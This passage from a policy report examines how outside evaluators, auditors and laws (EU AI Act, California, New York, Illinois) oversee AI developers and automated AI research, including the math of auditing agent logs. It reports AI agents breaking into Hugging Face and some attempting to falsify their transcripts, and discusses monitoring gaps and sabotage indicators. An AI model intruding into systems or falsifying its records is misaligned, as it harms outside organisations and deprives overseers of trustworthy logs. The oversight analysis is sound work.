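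*Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and tokens to run them. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a company could still withdraw the access METR needs to do this work. Evaluators also need funding. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for the work if it is to grow.

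**The right to publish** can vary even within one company. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The third tier adds employee-like access, which only METR has so far.

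Redactions can be harmless. Lucas Sato of METR said that METR had removed details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report from its evaluation of GPT-5. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that OpenAI's review was reasonable because the evaluation was not meant as formal oversight. The redactions in METR's November report on Anthropic were more serious, because they removed much of the supporting evidence. An evaluator's right to say that something is missing, and how much it matters, is therefore useful, but it doesn't let readers check the evaluator's reasoning.

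Who can remove the evaluators may matter most. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and a company that does so can usually decline to invite an evaluator back. This can affect a report even if the company makes no threat, as METR acknowledged about its Hugging Face report. Fixed terms for evaluators would help, as would requiring a company to publish its reasons if it ends the work early.

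A company can also limit what outside evaluators learn by discouraging its staff from talking to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders cannot tell from the public statements who is right. But if employees believe they could lose their jobs over such conversations, they will tell evaluators less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

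### How many records must an auditor read?

Even an evaluator with complete access can't read everything. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p of an agent's records. A randomly chosen record misses it with probability 1 − p, so n random records all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance, the auditor needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 0.05 when pn is about 3. The auditor therefore has to read about 3/p records, which is 300 for a behaviour that occurs once in 100 records and 300,000 for one that occurs once in 100,000. At two minutes each, reading 300,000 records would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's working time.

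A behaviour that occurs in one of every 100,000 agent decisions would still occur 10,000 times in a billion decisions, which is roughly how many Anthropic's monitor checks in a month.

By the same calculation, an auditor who reads 1,000 random records and finds nothing can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. To have a 95% chance of finding a single catastrophic act among a billion records, the auditor would have to read 95% of them, so sampling is the wrong way to look for one. A better approach is to check the places where such an act would have consequences, for example by comparing the cluster's list of jobs with the approvals.

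The formula also assumes that the auditor chooses the records. If the company chooses them, 300,000 clean records may show only that it picked clean ones. With a Merkle tree, once the company has anchored the root and the number of entries, the evaluator can pick entry numbers at random and request those entries with their proofs. The company can refuse to provide an entry, but it can't substitute a different one. This check doesn't cover anything that never entered the log.

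**Targeted search** greatly reduces how much an auditor must read. Suppose a search for suspicious words marks 1% of the records and catches half of all instances of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 records. The behaviour then appears in one in 2,000 marked records, so the auditor needs to read only about 6,000 of them. But the auditor never sees the other half of the instances, and can't estimate how many the search missed without a random sample of unmarked records. A random sample of messages exposed an even larger gap in OpenAI's first search after the Hugging Face intrusion.

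AI-assisted review lets the auditor cover many more records. Suppose an AI reads 300,000 records, catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless records. It will flag about 3,000 harmless records along with two or three true cases, and a person can check those in about 100 hours. Because the AI misses some cases, the chance of finding at least one true case falls from 95% to about 91%. The auditor would need 375,000 records to get back to 95%.

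These error rates are invented, and real ones are hard to determine. AI agents did most of the reading in METR's Hugging Face investigation, and Ryan Greenblatt later wrote that their outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones). An auditor can test an AI reader by planting known cases of misbehaviour among the records and counting how many it finds. The result probably overstates how well the reader detects kinds of misbehaviour the auditor didn't think to plant. It therefore makes sense to have people read a small random sample without help from a search or a model, mainly to find what both have missed.

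### Does disclosure produce understanding?

One objection to disclosure is that it mostly produces paperwork. A company can hand over a million log entries or publish a polished summary without helping the reader understand anything. Writing and storing this material also takes time the company could spend fixing problems.

*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) gives the objection some support. The study interviewed 13 employees of one large technology organisation, eight in technical roles and five in others such as product management and design. Each had built a system of several cooperating agents and used it in their daily work. They disagreed about what transparency was for. Some wanted to see what each agent knew at every moment, so they could find bugs. Others thought users mainly needed to know what the system could not do, or wanted a diagram of how the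 agents communicated.

Naik and colleagues conclude that these needs can conflict. Detail that helps a developer may overwhelm a user, and a summary written for users may leave out what an auditor needs. One participant observed that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. Another described the catch-22 in the paper's title, that transparency is crucial to long-term trust but people may first want proof that a system works, and ask about transparency only once they have begun to rely on it.

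The study is a good argument against giving everyone the same material. It is much weaker evidence that disclosure fails, because it collected opinions and did not test whether anyone understood a system better after seeing its records. It also did not examine outside auditors.

Readers can come to understand what is disclosed to them if they have a definite question, enough time and the right to ask for more. METR, for example, read the Hugging Face transcripts and explained the attack differently from OpenAI, and so arrived at a different repair. Many audits require less understanding. An auditor can compare a list of training runs with the approvals without knowing how any of the models work.

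The catch-22 is a reason to start keeping records early, even if nobody wants to read them yet. Summaries can wait until there is a reader. A company can test a summary by giving it to someone outside the team and asking which models came from dataset 1. If that person finds model A but misses model B, the summary needs rewriting.

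## What laws and signed commitments require

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could stop inviting them. A law can require a company to give access to people it did not choose, set a deadline for answering them, and impose fines for refusing. The European Union and three American states now have such laws for the largest AI developers. Most of the duties begin when a company offers a model or product to others, so they cover only part of research agents' work.

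### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed record-keeping rules for high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. The rules bind the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, even if the provider is based outside the EU. Some also bind the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

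Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires every high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The log must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists individual fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. For these systems, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. Providers of other systems choose their own fields. Article 13, reproduced in a compliance guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025), requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

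Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The minimum for logs is six months, although the system's purpose or another law can require longer. Three years after a disputed decision, an authority could therefore still read the design documentation but might find no logs from the day of the decision. Authorities can demand both kinds of record and, under stricter conditions, the source code.

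Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can disregard or reverse its output and can halt it with a stop button or similar control. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal stops a system from reaching new customers, while recall takes it out of use for existing ones. National authorities can also order any of these measures. Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted.

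An agent that filters training data at an AI company is on none of the high-risk lists.

### The exemption for research

Article 2 exempts from the Act any system or model developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

Model A in the invented case is used internally and has never been on sale, but the second exemption may still not cover it, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Recital 97, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the Act, lifts the duties on models that developers use themselves if the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. An agent that writes code for the next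 commercial model could well be essential to that product. Under the same recital, models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company could reasonably argue either way about whether its research agents are exempt.

### General-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation up to date. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training methods, the computing power used, and where the data came from and how the developer cleaned and filtered it. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content.

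The Act therefore reaches some research, but only after the fact. If the fictional company releases model B, the documentation has to explain where dataset 2 came from, so it should mention model A's outputs, even though model A never left the company. Annex XI does not clearly require the developer to describe the filter used to produce dataset 1. It also does not require the developer to say which agent changed the filter, on whose instructions or with whose approval.

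Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks (including risks from development), secure the models and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it, which can happen while the model is still in training.

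The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, and Meta declined. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act by other means. Signatories agree to keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model's release, and records of serious incidents for at least five years. They also agree to evaluate models at chosen points during development, and to continue only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. If not, they must take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

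A signatory to the Code has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm.

### Dates, fines and unfinished standards

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending regulation, 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules from 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause.

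Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models (with access to source code if necessary), and require developers to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The July amendment gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

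Engineers need a technical standard to know exactly what a compliant log contains. The European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still under development in December 2025, when AESIA last revised its guide. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, was also at the draft stage in 2025. Neither is aimed at the work of research agents. A company can build to a draft, but it is legally presumed to comply only if it follows a finished European standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal.

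### California

California's SB 53 of 2025, in force since January 2026, is the first of the three state laws and the model for the other two. Its text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

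A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

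The law addresses **internal use** more than most product laws do. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must describe how the developer reviews those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The law does not define "extensively". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's records law.

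The company doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it makes the model available to a third party other than an evaluator. If it never releases model A, the public may never learn that the model exists.

SB 53 also requires developers to keep very few records. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the removed text for five years. The law does not require developers to keep agents' logs, training data or old checkpoints, and it does not expressly empower the Office of Emergency Services to demand them. A developer could delete an agent's log the day after recording it without breaking SB 53, unless it had promised in its own framework to keep the log. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

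The law protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators are not on this list, so the law would offer limited help to an employee who lost their job for talking to an embedded one, although other employment laws might apply.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on third-party assessment of AI. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards of independence and transparency. Neither law generally requires developers to undergo an audit. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, supported both bills but wrote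 that the company would prefer Congress to make technical assessments compulsory.

### New York and Illinois

When the governor signed it in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act prohibited deployments that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that version with much less strict rules, close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes lower penalties and a later start. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

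The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same five-year rule for redacted material and the same quarterly summaries, but the state must agree to any other schedule. It also prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, so the requirement falls short of a licence for research. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day plus its unpaid share of the programme's costs. The state office can add reporting rules later, for example on what a company must disclose after an incident. Universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research.

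Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and the annual audits begin in 2028.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must keep the full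 report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

The audit tests whether a developer meets the law's requirements and follows its own framework, and it must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. If a framework said that a named manager must approve each model before extensive internal use, an auditor could compare those approvals with the cluster's list of jobs. A vague framework would give the auditor much less to check. The developer also chooses the auditor and can hire a different one next year, so the ban on paying by result removes only the most direct form of pressure on the auditor.

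### Would the July intrusion have counted?

All three states use the same four definitions of a "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes such behaviour during evaluations designed to bring it out.

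The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries. Some did try to falsify their transcripts during a hacking test that was not designed to provoke deception. Whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk is debatable, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report the intrusion.

If it did count, California's 15-day deadline would have run from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July to 4 August. The 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow would have ended on 23 July. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI disclosed the incident sooner than any of these deadlines, telling Hugging Face on the day of the discovery and the public a day later.

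Reports under these laws go to the state, so none would have entitled Hugging Face to be told about the intrusion. Lehane writes that OpenAI has advocated a duty to notify organisations whose security its models breach.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

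The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. An external auditor could in principle examine research before release, but a commitment to have one does not specify which records the auditor may open or how long the company must keep them. It also does not empower any authority to order a model withdrawn from use. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the accord probably adds less than their embedded evaluators do.

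### How OpenAI maps its practice to the rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one developer answers several of these laws with a single document. It serves as the framework that SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the safety framework that the EU's Code requires. OpenAI matches the main duties to its practice as follows:

- **Model reports.** OpenAI documents its risk assessments in a model report, which also serves as the transparency report under SB 53. Every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.
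- **Incidents.** A response plan covers detection, severity, root cause and containment. Staff then check whether any law requires a report.
- **Security.** Access to the weights of unreleased models requires measures such as approval by several people and detailed logging.
- **Changes.** OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

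The framework also names who is responsible. OpenAI OpCo LLC answers for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance in the EU.

OpenAI's governance framework is weakest on internal use. OpenAI applies it mainly to models it has released to others, and to internally used models only in some cases and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general and includes circumventing oversight only as an example. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may fill some of this gap, but the governance framework alone doesn't show how much. The governance framework also sets no retention period for agents' logs and contains nothing about returning a model to an earlier version.

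### Can a regulator make a developer undo training?

A developer can withdraw a product within hours without rolling back the training decision behind it.

The EU's rules come closest to requiring a rollback as well. If a high-risk system breaks the rules on training data, its provider must either withdraw it or bring it into conformity, which may require retraining. However, the provider does not have to have kept a checkpoint that would make retraining practical. The Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a systemic risk, which the developer might do by retraining the model or by filtering its outputs. The power in Article 14 to reverse an output applies to a single result, such as a rejected job application.

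In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. An order like this does not require the company to restore an earlier model. It also comes after a legal violation and does not create a general duty to prepare for rollback.

None of the three state laws requires a developer to stop using, withdraw or retrain a faulty model, but all of them penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. A company that promised in its framework to keep the starting points of all its training runs, and to test each year that it could restore them, would therefore make rollback an enforceable duty. It could drop the promise by publishing a revised framework and a justification within 30 days, so the laws give it little reason to make the promise.

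The fictional company could therefore keep using model A without breaking any express duty to roll it back, as long as the fault posed no catastrophic risk and the model stayed inside the company. The table compares what the laws and commitments require.

| Instrument | Transparency | Traceability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Instructions for deployers; authorities can demand documents and logs | Automatic logs for at least six months; documentation for ten years | Stop function; correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall; no duty to keep checkpoints |
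| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, with the Code of Practice | Public summary of training content; AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | Origin and filtering of training data; under the Code, old documentation for ten years and incident records for five | Commission can require risk reduction, withdrawal or recall; no specific duty to retrain |
| California SB 53 | Public framework and release reports; confidential summaries on internal use; incident reports in 15 days | Redacted text for five years; no logging duty | None, unless the developer's framework promises it |
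| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules for independent assessors and a registry of auditors | No general logging duty for developers | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement; incident reports in 72 hours | Redacted text for five years; no logging duty | None, unless the developer's framework promises it |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Much as in New York, plus an annual audit with a redacted public report | Auditor sees necessary materials; full audit report kept during deployment and for five years after | None, unless the developer's framework promises it |
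| White House Accord | External auditor and board committee, without legal force | Internal controls, without a statutory retention period | No enforceable duty |

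## Proposals for automated AI research

The adopted laws let AI companies set their own rules for most internal research. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to help build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down later through international coordination, but did not specify how this would work. More detailed proposals range from publishing a few statistics to opening nearly all AI research to rival companies and foreign governments.

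### Measuring how much research AI does

At a minimum, developers could measure how much of their research is automated. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over research and whether people can still supervise it. They focus mainly on the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap because researchers lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors. It could also narrow the gap because agents leave much fuller logs than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that employees would not accept.

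These are seven of the indicators, with Chan and colleagues' ratings of how sensitive the information is:

| Indicator | What the company records | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff views | Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up each kind of task | Low |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | Moderate |
| Permission lists | Which actions agents may take without human approval | Moderate to high |
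| Defects | Share of AI-produced work with faults, and the time until someone finds them | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour | Moderate to high |
| High-stakes decisions | How far AI shaped decisions such as launching a training run | High |
| Use of computing power | The split between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | High |

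A single indicator can be misleading. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on research, $8 billion of it on computing, so its capital share is 80%. If the share rises to 90% the next year, agents may have replaced researchers, or the company may have begun a very large training run. The split of computing power helps to distinguish these explanations, because the agents' work would appear as internal use.

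Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their indicators lag behind events. In the invented case, the faulty filter would appear in the defect statistics on day 20 at the earliest. The indicators could also stay nearly flat just before a large change. If people still do one essential task, such as choosing the direction of research, automating it could speed up everything else while barely changing the indicators.

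Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and might understate automation because they fear regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside bodies check the figures or run the staff surveys. This would work for surveys and rough estimates of computing power, but outsiders can't count sabotage attempts that the company never noticed.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) objects that an indicator without a threshold is no guide to action. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on automation, but neither has proposed a level at which it would limit the work. This is a fair criticism of the companies, though a sensible threshold would be hard to choose without collecting the data first.

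### What the Institute for Progress would make public

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the employees' letter in an August 2026 report with 23 recommendations. The IFP wants companies to voluntarily publish measurements of AI capabilities in general, of the skills that matter for AI research, and of their own use of AI in research. It wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks, what incidents occur, and how they intend their models to behave.

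IFP supports the reporting rules in several bills before Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including whether they were associated with internal use, and to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require companies to report to the government when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research, even if nothing has gone wrong.

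A 72-hour deadline doesn't help if nobody has noticed the incident, and OpenAI took about two weeks to notice its agents' first message board. The definition of an incident matters too. IFP reads the California and New York laws as not requiring OpenAI to disclose the July intrusion, and on that reading a federal law with the same definition wouldn't require it either.

IFP disagrees with Chan and colleagues about how much the public should see. IFP thinks leading developers in the US and China already know most industry-wide technical measurements. It argues that the public's interest in how particular companies automate research outweighs commercial secrecy, and points out that OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training methods in 2020. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry totals. Companies would probably accept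 totals more readily, but a total could hide a single company that had stopped reviewing its agents' work.

### Policies worth having either way

IFP admits that nobody knows how much automation will accelerate AI. METR's simple forecasting model has AI doing over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in capabilities as of August 2026. IFP therefore looks for low-regret policies, which would be worth having even if the worries turned out to be wrong. A policy should:

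- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Incident reporting does fairly well on this test. IFP's proposal for voluntary disclosure does less well on the fourth criterion, because a company that publishes how it divides its computing power gives that information to rivals that publish nothing. IFP wants industry bodies to encourage disclosure, but this would solve the problem only if all the main competitors took part.

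IFP also defines "pacing" more precisely than the letter does. The government and companies would agree in advance on thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research, to protecting society against new AI capabilities, or to serving customers. AI could still advance much faster than it does today.

The hard part is choosing the thresholds. Bodkin and colleagues cite interviews with 25 AI researchers, some of whom doubted that anyone could define a useful red line for automated research. One said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger. But IFP hopes that concrete thresholds will make compromise easier. People disagree partly because they make different predictions, and someone who expects AI never to cross a threshold gives up little by accepting it.

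### Checking what a rival does with its chips

If one country respects such a threshold and another ignores it, the second may gain a lead. IFP therefore wants companies and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to form a consortium for verification technology. It describes four approaches:

- Meters in a data centre record its power draw, and inspectors infer what kind of work the chips are doing.
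- Secure mechanisms in the chips confirm claims about their use without revealing private data.
- An automatic system repeats a small sample of the computations and compares the results, much as a verifier of training data repeats short segments of a run.
- A trusted AI system reads sensitive records, answers a narrow question such as "did they break the agreement?", and then has its memory wiped.

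The consortium would hold a contest to find weaknesses. Each team would get a small computing cluster and make mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Prizes would go to teams that cheated without getting caught, or that proved another team had cheated. The consortium would also build a pilot data centre to show that the parts work together at a reasonable cost.

IFP argues that without such tools, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres, and pacing would amount to a pause. But the tools are far from ready. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Monitoring known data centres can't reveal secret ones, so IFP leaves that search to intelligence agencies. Even a reliable power meter probably wouldn't show whether a training run was dangerous.

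### What human approval should involve

Other proposals would set conditions for the research itself. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule is meant to let a person stop a dangerous step before it happens, but a manager could arguably comply by approving a training run without reading the request.

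In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to make the rule more specific. They held a two-day workshop where the 20 participants broadly agreed on four safeguards and on when developers should have them in place.

The first two should be in place by the time agents do most of a company's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software researchers and engineers. For example, a company has passed this point if it would lose 40% of its productivity without the agents and 30% without half of those staff. By then, the company should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models. It should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting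 an unauthorised training run.

The other two safeguards apply to a possibly higher level of capability. At this level, agents could quickly improve AI until it was able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would need little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Before agents reach this level, developers should be ready to tell their home governments promptly about new catastrophic risks, and to protect their software from thieves, employees and the AI systems themselves.

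The case for acting early is that an agent might damage AI development in ways that are hard to notice and reverse. For example, it could hide dangerous knowledge in the next model's training data. Clymer and colleagues also estimate that most safety practices take over two years to prepare.

However, the two thresholds are not binding. Clymer and colleagues describe them as communication tools rather than triggers for action, and no company will lay off half its researchers to test whether it has reached them. OpenAI's decision to let the June run continue showed that detection alone is also not enough. Clymer and colleagues recommend a plan for restricting agents' access when something looks suspicious, but the plan will only help if people follow it.

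### Asking researchers to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test directly whether people understand what they approve. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method, and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without help from AI. As a group, the researchers must understand the design thoroughly and know the main results well, but they do not have to explain a model's inner workings better than the rest of the field can.

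If a team fails, it must stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the problem. If a team keeps failing, the company suspends its authority to release anything, withdraws the affected releases and adds safeguards. In the invented case, an auditor could have asked the engineer why the filter's threshold was 0.4, and wanting more data by the evening would not have been a good reason.

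Bodkin and colleagues argue for the audits on the grounds that approval means little if the approver doesn't understand the work. They also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully, and expect the possibility of an audit to have a similar effect.

A researcher may explain a change clearly and still be wrong about its effects. The audits also cover only a sample, so they are better at finding a team that routinely fails to understand its work than at finding one bad change. Bodkin and colleagues present the audits as a complement to safety tests. They report that human reviewers are writing fewer comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects, which suggests that attention is declining but doesn't show that the audits would reverse the decline.

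### Safety cases for training

While an audit of this kind examines work already under way, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer beforehand. Feakins, Habli and Morgan define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would apply the idea earlier, and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

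OpenAI had done something similar in August. It held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to gather evidence that the model would behave as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

The September guidelines describe what should support such a case. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should check training data by hand as well as with agents, and attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses. They should store agents' transcripts where nobody can later edit them. A monitoring system should alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

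In a safety case, a developer must state its assumptions so that others can challenge them. If the argument depends on a sandbox having no route to the internet, a reviewer can try to find one. But OpenAI would both write the argument and decide whether it was good enough. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new behaviour can appear at each new level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts whether the guidelines would be enough but thinks fully following them would be a great improvement.

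The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to an agent that filters documents for an ordinary fine-tuning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, partly closes this gap. It says OpenAI has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release, though this slows releases. OpenAI's internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee. An outside reviewer who could reject a safety case would be a much stronger check.

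### Plan A

Plan A, a 2026 proposal for managing the arrival of superintelligence, comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The US and China would jointly regulate the most advanced AI development through "total research transparency", so that neither had to cut corners for fear of the other. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, almost anything one AI researcher could see would be visible to everyone, including training code and designs. Anyone could also run the same experiments. Model weights would stay locked away even from researchers, and customer data would remain private.

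One argument for giving outsiders access to everything is that they could notice dangers nobody had thought to ask about. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had to justify how each question related to a known risk, and could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the author compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. With full access, a researcher could follow up on something odd without first explaining why it mattered.

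Openness would also make rules easier to enforce. Many companies say they avoid putting "too much" training pressure on a model's written reasoning, but outsiders can't easily judge what that means. Under Plan A, researchers at a rival company could read the training code and object. They would have the expertise to understand it and a strong incentive to catch a competitor breaking the rules. Openness would also make it much harder for a company to train a model with secret loyalties and supply it to a government.

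These are good arguments, but they assume each side shows everything. A secret laboratory would not appear in the shared research, so Plan A would still need inspections, intelligence or the kind of verification that IFP wants to develop. Somebody would also have to read the material, and METR's experience with the Hugging Face transcripts suggests that AI would do much of the reading.

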